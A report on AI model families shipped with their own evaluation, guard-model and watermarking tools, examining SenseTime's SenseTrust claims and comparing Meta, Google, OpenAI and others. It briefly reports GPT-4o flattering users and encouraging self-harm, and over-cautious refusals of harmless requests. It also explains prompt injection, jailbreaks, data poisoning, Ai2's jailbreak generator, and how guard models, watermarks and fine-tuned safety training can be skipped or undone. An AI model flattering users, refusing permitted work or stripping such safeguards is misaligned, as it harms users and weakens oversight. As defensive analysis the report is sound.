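# AI model families released with their own evaluation, risk-defence and watermarking tools

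## What does it mean to release a model family with its own safety tools?

A *bundled release* is a model family that a developer releases or offers together with its own safety tools. These can include tests that measure how a model behaves, filters that screen its inputs and outputs, and hidden marks that make its content recognisable later. SenseTime (2023), a Chinese AI company, launched its SenseTrust toolbox alongside an upgrade of its SenseNova models. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral have also released combinations of general-purpose models and safety tools. The same company usually builds the model, the safeguard and the test, so it matters what each part does and who runs it.

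### Models and the people who run them

The models in these bundles are foundation models. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for any model that developers train on broad data, generally without hand-labelled examples, and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is an unfinished component of an AI system, and somebody still has to build the rest. Every application built on the model also inherits its defects.

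A *model family* is a set of related models under one name, usually in several sizes or for several kinds of data. Google DeepMind's model card (the developer's description of a model) for *Gemma 4 31B* lists five sizes, the smallest meant for phones and laptops and the largest with about 31 billion parameters. Parameters, or *weights*, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model produces. All five models accept text and images, and three also accept audio. Because the models differ, a safety test of the largest does not cover the one used on phones.

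An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A *hosted model* runs on the servers of its developer or another provider, and people use it through an app or an API (an interface for other software). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider range of release options, from models that no outsider can use to releases that include the training data and code. Most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers withhold the training data and code.

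For safety tools, the most important point on that scale is where the weights become downloadable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. After an April update, outside testers found that the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because the copies were already on other people's machines.

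A model can also move from restricted access to open weights. The Chinese developer Z.AI first gave its GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then widened access and opened an API, and finally published the weights. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI co-wrote.

The *deployer* is the person or organisation that builds a model into a product or service. The EU AI Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, instead distinguish a "downstream provider", which integrates a model into a system, from a "deployer", which uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. A bank that builds a customer chatbot on Gemma and runs it would be both. Here, "deployer" has the everyday sense and covers the bank in either role.

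### Three kinds of tool

*Evaluation* measures a model but does not block anything by itself. An *evaluation suite* is a set of tests and scoring rules, for instance one that counts how often a model suggests insecure code. Developers run evaluations before release, and anyone with access can repeat them afterwards. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from the research organisation GovAI, treats evaluation results as an input to decisions about release conditions, the design of other safeguards, and changes after launch.

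*Risk defence* works while the system is running. Its most common form is the *guard model*, a separate model that classifies a prompt or response as within or outside a safety policy. Risk defence also includes simpler filters and monitoring of users' behaviour.

*Watermarking* adds a hidden signal to generated content that a detector can pick up after the content has left the system. Bengio and colleagues explain that this signal is usually a slight bias in word choice for text, a faint pattern over the pixels for images, and a subtle pattern in the sound wave for audio. A watermark helps someone establish where a text came from, but it doesn't make a harmful text less harmful.

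### One request through a full bundle

Suppose a shop offers its suppliers a writing assistant, and a supplier asks it for a description of a kitchen knife. The developer has already evaluated the model. A system that uses every kind of tool then handles the request roughly as follows.

1. **Prompt check.** The shop's software passes the request to a guard model, which returns a verdict. Ordinary code then acts on the verdict: it lets the prompt through, blocks it, or logs it for a person to look at. A crude guard model might trip over the word "knife" here.
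2. **Generation.** The main model writes the description. Had the request been for something dangerous, the model might have refused at this point because of its own training, even if the prompt check had missed it.
3. **Watermark.** In Google's text watermark, SynthID Text, the mark goes in during generation. The model assigns a score to each candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the watermarking code adjusts those scores using secret keys. The adjustments are too small for a reader to notice, but they leave a statistical trace across many words.
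4. **Response check.** A guard model classifies the finished text before the supplier sees it. This second check exists because a harmless-looking prompt can still draw out a harmful answer.
5. **Detection.** Weeks later the description turns up on another website, and someone runs it through a detector. The one that Google's *SynthID* documentation describes has three possible outputs: watermarked, not watermarked, or uncertain.

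Who operates these steps depends almost entirely on where the model runs.

| Step | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Developer, before release and after | Developer before release; deployer for its own modified version |
| Prompt and response checks | Host, plus any the deployer adds | Deployer, if it installs them |
| Generation | Host's servers | Deployer's own or rented machines |
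| Watermark | Host, which keeps the keys | Deployer, which picks and guards its own keys |
| Detection | Host decides who may use the detector | Deployer trains a detector and decides who may use it |

OpenAI's own services are an example of the hosted column. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how small, fast classifiers first pick out content in a sensitive area such as biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks that content against a detailed policy. In some launches that year, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. A shop that builds on such a service gets these checks without installing anything and cannot turn them off.

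To use SynthID Text with downloaded weights, the shop must generate samples with and without the mark, train a detector to tell them apart, and deploy both the watermark and the detector, according to *Introducing SynthID Text* by Hugging Face, which runs the main site for downloading open-weight models. It must also keep its keys secret, because anyone who has them can copy the mark. Deployers can agree to share keys and a detector if their models split text into tokens in the same way. Without such an agreement, a detector trained for one shop's keys does not work on text from another's, and Google does not hold the keys to text that other people generate with Gemma on their own computers. Tse and colleagues count it among the risks of open-weight release that these local users can skip the watermark, whereas a hosting company can mark everything it serves.

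### Safeguards inside the model and around it

In step 2 of that path, the model itself acts as a safeguard, by refusing or by lacking the dangerous knowledge. This is easy to overlook because no separate software is involved. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls such strategies "model-based", and they include filtering the training data and fine-tuning the model (training it further on chosen examples). It separates them from "scaffolding-based" strategies, which are external tools such as content filters and watermarks.

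On a hosted service, the host controls both the safety training and the guard models, and a user may not be able to tell which of them stopped a request. When someone downloads the model, the safety training is already in the weights, but guard models have to be fetched and connected separately. A user can avoid a guard model by not running it. Removing safety training takes some effort, though not much. The UK AI Security Institute says current fine-tuned defences can be undone in minutes with dozens of training examples. It still sees uses for external tools that anyone can switch off, because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misuse and give honest deployers something to build on.

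The same division affects how to read a test result. Google DeepMind ran its safety tests of Gemma 4 without filters, so those results describe the trained model alone. A test of a finished chatbot measures the model and its filters together, and a good score may depend heavily on filters that people who download the model won't have.

### Three forms of bundling

In a hosted service, safety tools such as OpenAI's classifiers are already running when the deployer starts using the service. The deployer gets protection by default and relies on the developer's account of most of how it works.

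Other developers publish the tools as optional downloads alongside open weights. Examples are Meta's *Llama Protections*, which grew out of a project called Purple Llama, and Google's *Responsible Generative AI Toolkit*, which accompanies Gemma. Meta recommends that deployers check and filter all inputs and outputs and combine its tools with other guardrails, but deployers decide whether to follow this advice. Outsiders can download and test these tools, which they cannot do with a classifier that runs in someone else's data centre.

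SenseTrust is an example of a separate governance platform, a product with its own name that the developer uses on its own models and offers to other organisations.

A model can "come with" safety tools in different senses. In a hosted service, the tools are in operation if the developer's description is accurate. Tools offered as companion downloads are available but not necessarily in use. For a platform, the meaning depends on which of its functions the developer applied to which models.

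### Borderline cases

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b to follow its safety policies, but released them on 5 August 2025 without a guard model. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some deployers would need to add safeguards to match the protections around OpenAI's hosted models. OpenAI called the document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would be building the systems. The release falls outside the definition of a bundled release because its safeguard was built into the models rather than supplied as a separate tool. OpenAI also tested the models for dangerous abilities, but it published its conclusions rather than the tests themselves.

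Twelve weeks later, on 29 October, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guard models fine-tuned from the gpt-oss models. They have the same sizes and licence as the originals, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* recommends them for classifying content against a policy that the deployer supplies. From that date it seems fair to call the combined offer a bundle, since the definition covers tools *offered* with a family as well as tools released on the same day. It would be wrong to backdate the label, because anyone who built a product on gpt-oss in August had no matching guard model. They still have none unless they went back for it, since OpenAI does not serve the guard models through its API or ChatGPT and users must run them on machines they control.

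A deployer may buy a guardrail product from a company that had no part in making the model. This is not a bundled release, though the protection may be as good or better. The incentives also differ, because the guardrail vendor has no model of its own to promote. The distinction is somewhat less clear for Google's toolkit. *Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM* (Mullins, 2024) announced features that Google had designed to work with any language model. A deployer who applies SynthID Text to a Llama model is combining a tool from Google's bundle with a model from Meta's. "Bundled" is best understood as describing what a developer offers, which may differ greatly from the system a deployer runs.

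### Counting hits and false alarms

It takes two percentages to describe how well a guard model or watermark detector works, but developers often give only one. The *detection rate*, or recall, is the share of harmful (or watermarked) items that the tool flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless (or unmarked) items that it flags.

Take an invented example in which a guard model screens 1,000 prompts, 50 of them harmful.

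| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless prompts | 38 | 912 | 950 |

The detection rate is 45/50, or 90%, and the false-positive rate is 38/950, or 4%. Even with these rates, nearly half of the flagged prompts (38 of 83) were harmless.

The share of alarms that are false rises as harmful prompts become rarer, and they presumably are rare on most services. If 100 prompts in 100,000 are harmful, the same tool catches 90 of them and also flags 3,996 harmless ones, so about 98% of its alarms are false. The detection rate alone doesn't show this, since even a tool that flagged every prompt would have a detection rate of 100%.

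The two rates also trade off against each other. Most such tools compute a score and flag anything above a threshold, so lowering the threshold flags more harmful items but also more harmless ones. Google lets deployers of SynthID Text set the detector's thresholds to reach the error rates they want. OpenAI handles the trade-off by using fast classifiers designed for high recall, then having the slower model review what they flag.

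## What did SenseTime bundle with SenseNova, and which claims can outsiders check?

SenseTime launched the SenseNova family on 10 April 2023 and added SenseTrust that July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. It published figures for SenseTrust's tools, such as 99% for watermark extraction and up to 98% for detecting manipulated inputs. Outsiders can try several of the models, but they cannot reproduce any of the figures from what SenseTime published with them. The certificates and ratings the company has since received cover other things.

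### The models and the toolbox

The fullest account of SenseNova and SenseTrust is SenseTime's *商汤大模型伦理原则与实践白皮书* (2023), a white paper on ethics for large models produced with a research centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. SenseNova's applications at the time were SenseChat, a Chinese-language chatbot, and four generators: SenseMirage for images, SenseAvatar for videos of digital humans, and SenseSpace and SenseThings for 3D content. SenseTrust has tools for the data that go into a model, the model itself and its applications.

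The data tools are used before training. One anonymises biometric data, number plates and text in documents. Customers can choose a version that lets them restore the original data later, though the data are then not strictly anonymous. Another tool looks for *poisoned* data, which are examples an attacker has planted in a training set to make the model misbehave, often only when a particular trigger appears. The tool flags anomalies, checks whether they are poisoned, selects a removal method for that type of poison and traces the source. SenseTime also offers a "data sandbox", in which several data owners can train a model together without showing each other their data.

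At the model level, SenseTrust first inspects a model and then tries to repair it. For "small models", such as those that check whether a live person is in front of a camera, the user supplies the model and test data and gets a one-click inspection. For large generative models, SenseTime built a test set on the scale of a million items. If an inspection finds weaknesses, SenseTrust uses *robustness training*, which adds attack examples and deliberately varied data to the model's training. SenseTime has built this step into its own development process. The "AI firewall" filters suspicious inputs to a deployed model without retraining it.

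The firewall looks for *adversarial samples*, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to make a model misread them. Despite its name, it seems to do a different job from a guard model. SenseTime claims that it resists "mainstream" black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs, and physical attacks, in which the attacker changes a real object in front of a camera. These terms come largely from image recognition, SenseTime's older business. A filter that detects an altered face at a security gate would not necessarily catch a written request for malware.

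The application tools detect forgeries and add watermarks. The forgery detector concentrates on faces in edited photos, face swaps, animated stills and portraits from image generators. It checks whether expressions and movements are consistent, and combines this with analysis of frequency patterns, sound and text. The watermark hides a message in an image, video, audio file or text, and only a particular decoder with the right key can extract it.

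SenseTime described the July upgrade as "integrating" SenseTrust into SenseNova, which does not make clear how much of the toolbox each model uses. The company applied the watermark to SenseMirage and SenseAvatar. SenseNova also has content filters backed by human reviewers, but the white paper covers these separately from SenseTrust. SenseTime does not say whether the AI firewall protects SenseChat.

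### Five questions for each figure

To reproduce a percentage, an outsider needs to know what it measures, which version of the tool the company tested, what data and false-positive rate the company used, and what it compared the tool with. The version matters because developers keep changing their tools. The data matter because a detector does best on attacks that resemble the ones it was trained on, and because a much simpler tool might also score 95% on an easy test.

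These are the answers that SenseTime gave in its launch announcement and white paper:

| Published figure | Version | Test data | False-positive rate | What it counts | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data: over 95% | Not given | Not given | Not given | Detection rate | None |
| AI firewall: up to 98% | Not given | Not given | Not given | Detection rate, best case | None |
| Evaluation: over 30 dimensions | Not given | SenseTime's own test set | Does not apply | Number of topics | None |
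| Watermark: 99% or more, 256 bits | Not given | Cropped and compressed files, amount not given | Not given | Bits or whole messages, not specified | None |
| Forgery detection: 99% or more | Not given | Unnamed "mainstream" datasets | Not given | Accuracy or precision, not specified | None for this figure |

The 95% detection rate for poisoned data appears only in the announcement. In a training set of a million examples, 1,000 of them poisoned, a tool with that rate would miss 50. If its false-positive rate were 1%, it would also throw out nearly 10,000 clean examples, and at 10% it would throw out nearly 100,000, which could damage the dataset. The type of poison matters too, because a detector could catch 95% of the obvious cases and miss most of the others. *大模型可信赖研究报告* (2023), a report on trustworthy large models that SenseTime wrote with the China Academy of Information and Communications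 Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, describes two common approaches to detection. Keyword rules find obvious cases quickly, while language models compare meanings to find subtler ones.

The firewall's "up to 98%" figure is its best result, and the average is unknown. A tool that caught 98% of one type of attack and 60% of every other would fit that claim. SenseTime also says the firewall needs no extra computation, which is surprising for a filter that has to examine every input.

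The 30 dimensions show how much a test covers, not how well any model did on it. SenseTime's two documents differ on what the dimensions are. The announcement lists adversarial security, robustness, backdoors (hidden triggers), interpretability and fairness as part of the test for generative models. The white paper lists those five under the inspection of small models, and lists ethics, security and capability under the large-model test. The difference may just be loose wording in the announcement, but the white paper's description of SenseChat's tests includes no backdoor test, so an outsider cannot tell whether anyone ran one.

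The forgery figure is ambiguous because the Chinese term, *jingdu*, can mean accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are right) or precision (the share of alarms that are right). If it means accuracy, and the tool flags 1% of honest applicants and misses 1% of forgers, a bank where one applicant in 1,000 is a forger would stop about ten honest applicants for every forger it caught.

The 99% also covers only the standard datasets. For newer forgeries, such as composites that involve the image generator Midjourney, SenseTime gives no absolute rate and claims only to be more than 20% better than comparable products. It does not name the products or say whether it means percentage points. If a rival catches 70%, the claim could mean that SenseTrust catches more than 84% or more than 90%. SenseTime makes a similar claim about attacks on the more than ten banks that use the detector, but the baseline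 is "comparable products" in the white paper and the "industry average" in the announcement.

### What 99% watermark extraction could mean

SenseTime's watermark holds 256 bits, each a 0 or 1. SenseTime and CAICT say that watermarks from AI services generally contain a user ID, details of the service and a time stamp. A single wrong bit could therefore link content to the wrong account.

If 99% is the share of messages that the decoder reads without a single mistake, then 99 of every 100 marked images yield the right message. But developers can also report the share of individual bits that the decoder gets right. If that is what SenseTime means, if errors hit each bit independently, and if nothing corrects them, the chance of reading all 256 bits correctly is

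0.99^256 ≈ 0.076

Only about 8% of messages would come through intact, and the average message would have two or three wrong bits. For 99% of messages to come through intact under the same conditions, the decoder could misread only about one bit in 25,000.

A real system could recover far more than 8% of messages with the same accuracy per bit. SenseTime and CAICT note that watermarks usually use error-correcting codes, which add spare bits that let the decoder repair mistakes. A very simple code stores each bit three times and takes a majority vote. About 93% of 256-bit messages would then be recovered intact, but each would take up 768 bits. If the image can hold only 256 bits, this code limits the message to 85 bits.

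Errors can also be concentrated in a few images. Suppose heavy cropping forces the decoder to guess every bit in 2% of images, and it reads the other 98% perfectly. Accuracy per bit is again 99%, because half the guesses are right, but the decoder recovers 98% of messages intact. So even a reader who knew that SenseTime was counting bits could not work out how many images it can trace.

Cropping is a weak point in SenseTime's evidence. In the main text of their joint report, SenseTime and CAICT warn that watermarks may become unreadable after someone edits or crops the content. In the appendix, SenseTime claims 99% extraction for its own watermark under cropping and compression. Both could be true if SenseTrust's watermark is unusually robust or the test crops were mild, but SenseTime gives no crop sizes. It also does not report how often the decoder finds a message in an image that never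 had one.

### Results for selected recipients

SenseTime tested SenseNova for risks and describes the methods in some detail. With SenseChat, testers used leading prompts to draw out private information and politically or ethically sensitive answers. They also swapped in synonyms and added irrelevant text to see whether the answers stayed consistent. With SenseMirage, they entered sensitive requests, then tried prompts from the training data to see whether the model would reproduce that data. SenseTime used the findings in further training.

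It concluded that SenseNova handled risks rather well compared with the main similar models worldwide, but it did not name those models or publish any scores. It wrote that it would provide the results only to selected recipients, for security reasons.

There are good reasons to keep some of this private. People could use a list of prompts that get past a model's safety training to misuse the model. SenseNova was in invitation-only testing, so SenseTime was presumably still fixing some of the weaknesses such prompts exploit. Test questions also become less useful once they are public, because developers may train on them, even by accident.

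These reasons apply much better to prompts and individual failures than to overall scores. SenseTime could have named the other models and published the number of prompts and each model's failure rate without giving an attacker much help. Without those details, readers have to take the company's word for the comparison. They also cannot tell how much of the result concerns political sensitivity, one of the two areas in SenseChat's safety test. A deployer outside China might not count that as safety at all. The selected recipients could in principle act as a check, but SenseTime did not identify them or say whether they may discuss what they read. Withholding this information fits poorly with the start of the white paper, where the company invites the whole of society to supervise its AI governance.

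### Certificates and ratings, 2023 to 2026

The 99% figures reappeared in December 2023 in the report with CAICT, where SenseTrust is the first of four company case studies. The case study closely follows the white paper and keeps the company's "we", so CAICT's name on the cover is not evidence that CAICT measured anything. SenseTime and CAICT also write in the report that the field lacks standards for testing large models, as well as effective tools and methods.

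SenseTime's ethics brochure, *商汤科技AI伦理与治理宣传手册* (2025), mentions SenseTrust only among the events of 2023 and gives no new figures. The company's annual sustainability report, *2025 年可持續發展報告* (2026), also lists the SenseTrust launch as a 2023 milestone. SenseNova had reached version 6.5 by then, so performance figures from July 2023 are weak evidence about the tools that accompany that version.

The brochure describes several forms of outside recognition. In 2023, for example, SenseTime received a founding member's certificate from the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority set up. The certificate shows that SenseTime joined an organisation that promotes trustworthy AI, but not that anyone tested SenseNova or SenseTrust.

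In January 2025 SenseTime passed a certification of its ethics committee's management system, in a pilot that China's science ministry and market regulator launched together. The committee grades each product's risk from E0 to E4. A team must redesign or abandon an E4 product, and the committee keeps reviewing E3 products after release. A certifier can check whether such a process exists and whether staff follow it, but this does not measure how many forged faces a detector catches.

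The CAICT rating is the easiest to misread because it measures capability, and its 30-plus indicators are different from SenseTrust's 30 dimensions. SenseTime announced in *A First in China* (2025) that its SenseNova Unified Large Model had received Level 4+, the highest grade, in CAICT's "Trusted AI" evaluation of multimodal models (models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images). The strengths SenseTime lists include understanding and generating different kinds of content, suitability for many industries and ease of use. The announcement doesn't mention any safety test or SenseTrust.

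CAICT also has ties to SenseTime. One of its institutes wrote the 2023 report with the company, and another ran the rating, using a standard that more than 60 organisations had developed. The chair of SenseTime's ethics committee sits on the industry ministry's AI standards committee and co-leads a national group on AI governance standards. Nothing suggests that the grade was improper, and standards bodies need people who build the technology. But SenseTime helps shape the rules for this kind of work, so a high mark under such rules is somewhat weaker evidence than a test by someone with no ties to the company.

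In the brochure, SenseTime writes that evaluation standards still lag behind risks such as false information and manipulative prompts. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, describes defences for AI as still exploratory and testing as harder than in conventional security. This may help explain why nobody has certified SenseTrust's figures, but SenseTime could have published the missing dataset names and false-positive rates without waiting for a standard. The company's goals for 2026 and 2027 include publishing reports on its ethics reviews, which could fill some of the gaps.

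### What an outsider could test

Web searches in English and Chinese found no outside test of SenseTrust. One may exist in the research literature or in the files of a bank that tested the forgery detector before buying it.

Outsiders can test some of SenseNova. SenseTime made SenseChat available to users in China in August 2023 and SenseMirage in September, according to its *About Us* page. Anyone with access can send SenseChat harmful and harmless requests and count the refusals, though this cannot isolate the effect of SenseTrust. In 2025 SenseTime also open-sourced SenseNova-SI, a model for spatial reasoning, which researchers can run on their own machines, but testing it would not settle the 2023 claims about the tools.

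The watermark is harder to check. A researcher can crop and compress pictures from SenseMirage, but needs the decoder and the key to tell whether the hidden message survived.

SenseTime's Open Platform on AI Security and Governance may be the best way for outsiders to check its claims. In 2023 SenseTime reported that it had made model inspection, watermarking and protection against poisoning available there. A researcher with access could submit a dataset with known clean and poisoned examples, then count how many poisoned examples the platform detects and how many clean ones it wrongly flags. They could also watermark a few thousand images, crop them by measured amounts and count how many of the embedded messages can still be recovered in full. These tests would depend on who can get an account and whether the terms allow them to publish the results. They would also only test the current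 tools, so nobody could confirm or refute the 2023 figures until SenseTime identified the version and data behind them.

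## Which other developers ship safety tools with their models?

Meta, Google, Alibaba, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Mistral all offer both open-weight models and their own safety tools. Outsiders can download and test most of these tools, unlike SenseTrust. Developers usually offer a guard model, sometimes with an evaluation suite, and only Google includes a watermark that deployers can add to text. Most of the tools came out after the models they support, and since late 2024 developers have increasingly promoted them for use with any company's models. Meta supplied guard models for three generations of its Llama family, but in August 2026 it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, without one.

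### Meta's tools for Llama

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, the same month that SenseTime launched SenseTrust. Meta advised developers to filter all of the model's inputs and outputs, but did not release its own filter until December. *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* announced this filter, Llama Guard, which screens prompts and responses, and a set of cybersecurity tests called CyberSecEval. People had already downloaded Llama models more than 100 million times, so many products presumably predate the filter.

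In *Announcing Purple Llama*, the programmer Simon Willison found that Meta mentioned *prompt injection* only once, in its Responsible Use Guide, and wrongly described it as an attempt to get around content restrictions. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an application passes to the model, such as a web page or an email. Meta later released a separate classifier to detect these attacks. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the current version looks for injected instructions as well as jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to override a model's safety training.

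Meta released safety tools at the same time as its Llama 3 models in April 2024. AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety at Meta* describes two safeguards from that release: Llama Guard 2 and Code Shield, which filters insecure code as a model produces it. Meta also updated CyberSecEval. This is probably Meta's clearest case of a bundled release, since a deployer could install the matching guard on the first day.

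The Llama 4 licence took effect on 5 April 2025, and the main tools followed on 29 April. Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025) introduced Llama Guard 4, which handles images as well as text, and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. It also introduced LlamaFirewall, which coordinates several guard models and other checks, and CyberSecEval 4, which added tests of how well models help defenders. By then Meta was calling the collection Llama Protections.

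Some of these tools are easier to get than others. To download Llama Guard 4, applicants must give their full legal name, date of birth and organisation on the page for Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, and accept the Llama 4 licence. Meta's audio watermark detector is less accessible. Meta offered it through a partner programme, starting with Zendesk, Bell Canada and AT&T, and invited other organisations to ask for information. The April announcement doesn't include a tool for watermarking Llama's text.

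### Google's toolkit and Gemma Scope

Google expanded its safety tools for the Gemma family during 2024. It released the first two Gemma 2 models in June. On 31 July, *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) announced a smaller model and two safety tools, ShieldGemma and Gemma Scope. Google's Responsible Generative AI Toolkit already included a method for building a classifier from a few examples, and Google Cloud sold access to ready-made classifiers. ShieldGemma added guard models in three sizes that deployers could run themselves. They cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Google recommended the smallest for live traffic and the two larger ones for work where speed matters less.

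Gemma Scope is a different kind of tool, for studying what happens inside the models. As Gemma 2 processes text, each layer represents it as long lists of numbers, and a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated ideas. This makes the lists very hard to read. Gemma Scope consists of *sparse autoencoders*, small neural networks that work in two steps:

1. The autoencoder converts a list from one point in the model into a much longer list in which nearly all the entries are zero.
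2. It then tries to rebuild the original list from the few entries that are not zero. During training, it gets better at this while keeping the number of active entries low.

Researchers can then look at which texts activate an entry and guess what it stands for. An entry might respond mostly to chemical names, for instance, or to flattery. People can browse these entries on the website Neuronpedia without writing code.

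Gemma Scope may help researchers find out why a model refused one dangerous request and answered another, which could lead to better tests or training. It doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of tool, because it doesn't score a model's safety, block requests or mark outputs. A shop that runs a chatbot on Gemma would get almost no immediate benefit from it. It is also tied more closely to its model family than the other tools here, since Google trained its autoencoders on Gemma 2's internal activations and they would not work on a Llama model.

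The watermark came in October 2024, four months after the first Gemma 2 models, when Google made SynthID Text open source.

### Guard models from other developers

Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released more of the underlying material than the companies did. *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit* (Dziri, 2024) describes a guard model, WildGuard; an attack generator, WildTeaming; an evaluation suite; and data for training both guards and general models. WildTeaming creates new attacks by combining jailbreak tactics from a set of 105,000 that Ai2 collected from real conversations with chatbots. Ai2 used it to make 262,000 training examples that other developers can use to make their models harder to jailbreak.

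WildGuard also detects whether a model refused a request, which helps testers find over-cautious models. If someone asks how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program), a helpful answer and a pointless refusal are both harmless, so a guard that checks only for harm would rate them the same. Dziri lists no watermark, and Ai2 did not tie the toolkit to its own OLMo model family, so the toolkit is closer to a public research kit than to a bundled release.

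IBM followed the bundled pattern in October 2024, when it released its Granite Guardian guard models together with the Granite 3.0 family.

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard in September 2025, some months after the Qwen3 models it is based on. Qwen describes it as the family's first guard model. One version, Gen, checks complete prompts and responses. The other, Stream, checks each token of a response as the main model generates it, so an application can stop a harmful answer partway through. Each version comes in three sizes, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters. Customers can run the guard themselves or use a guardrail service on Alibaba's cloud that includes the technology.

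NVIDIA offers a larger set of tools. In *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* (August 2026), the company presents its Nemotron models together with Garak, a scanner that probes a model for data leaks, prompt injections and jailbreaks, and NeMo Guardrails, which helps deployers enforce safety policies. NVIDIA also offers OpenShell, which restricts what an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) can see and do. OpenShell can prevent harm that a text filter would miss, because an agent without access to a company's payroll files, for example, cannot leak them however someone words the request.

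Mistral, a French developer, released Shieldstral on 4 August 2026. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* describes a guard model with 3 billion parameters that judges text and images and runs on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory. The deployer writes the safety policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image is suitable for a minor. Mistral did not release Shieldstral with a specific general-purpose model.

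### The releases compared

The first table sorts the tools by kind. Gemma Scope and LIT, a Google tool for debugging prompts, are listed under "evaluation" because it is the closest category, though not a good fit.

| Developer and date | Evaluation | Risk defence | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Purple Llama, December 2023 | CyberSecEval | Llama Guard | None |
| Meta, Llama Protections, April 2025 | CyberSecEval 4 | Llama Guard 4, Prompt Guard 2, LlamaFirewall | Audio detector, for partners |
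| Google, Gemma 2 and toolkit, June to October 2024 | LIT, Gemma Scope | ShieldGemma, method for custom classifiers | SynthID Text |
| Ai2, June 2024 | WildTeaming, evaluation suite | WildGuard | None |
| Alibaba, September 2025 | None announced with it | Qwen3Guard | None |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | None announced with it | gpt-oss-safeguard | None |
| NVIDIA, as offered in August 2026 | Garak | NeMo Guardrails, OpenShell | None |
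| Mistral, August 2026 | None announced with it | Shieldstral | None |

The second table gives the terms on which deployers get them.

| Tools | Licence | Timing | Default or optional | Use with other developers' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple Llama | Allows research and commercial use | Five months after Llama 2 | Optional | Yes |
| Llama Protections | Llama 4 licence for Llama Guard 4 | About three weeks after Llama 4 | Optional | Yes |
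| Google's tools | Gemma terms for ShieldGemma, open source for SynthID Text | One to four months after Gemma 2 | Optional | Yes, except Gemma Scope |
| Ai2's toolkit | Open code, data and weights | Not tied to a model release | Optional | Yes |
| Qwen3Guard | Apache 2.0 | Months after Qwen3 | Optional, also a cloud service | Yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Apache 2.0 | Twelve weeks after gpt-oss | Optional | Yes |
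| NVIDIA's tools | Open source | Separate releases | Optional | Yes |
| Shieldstral | Apache 2.0 | Not tied to a model release | Optional | Yes |

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and sell the material with few conditions.

Watermarks may be missing because deployers have less reason to ask for them than for guard models. A guard model protects the deployer that runs it from embarrassing or illegal output, while a text watermark mostly helps other people who come across the text later. SenseTime's customers had more reason to want watermarks, because image and video generators raise worries about forgery that a coding assistant does not.

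### Tools that work with any model

Google's toolkit had been for people building with open models such as Gemma, but in October 2024 Mullins offered it to developers "regardless of the model they choose". The additions included SynthID Text and a library that rewrites a deployer's prompt in response to feedback about a model's answers. Google also made LIT work with any language model from Hugging Face.

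Which models a safety tool works with depends on the input it needs. Most guard models need only text, so they can screen the output of any model, including one that the deployer reaches through an API. SynthID Text needs the model's token scores, so whoever runs the model has to install it. Gemma Scope needs the internal activations of the specific model on which Google trained it. Qwen3Guard-Stream is a partial exception among guard models because it reads text as Qwen tokens. With another model family, the software has to convert the text continuously as the answer is generated.

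ROOST, a non-profit that develops open-source tools for online safety, worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard for several months. OpenAI credits ROOST with identifying what developers needed, testing the model and writing documentation. ROOST also set up a community where researchers and companies share what they learn from using open models for moderation.

ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* argues for this arrangement because organisations can apply their own policies instead of OpenAI's, and nobody can withdraw the model once it is public. That permanence is an advantage over a hosted classifier, which its owner can change or switch off, but it also means OpenAI cannot recall a flawed version.

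OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open version of an *approach* that it uses internally, in a tool named Safety Reasoner, and it published separate test results for the two, which differed. ROOST therefore overstates the release when it describes it as access to a moderation model "currently used in some of the most consequential products". Researchers who find a weakness in gpt-oss-safeguard learn something about OpenAI's method, but not necessarily about the filter that protects ChatGPT. ROOST also helped to release the model, so its praise is not independent verification.

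### The Open Secure AI Alliance

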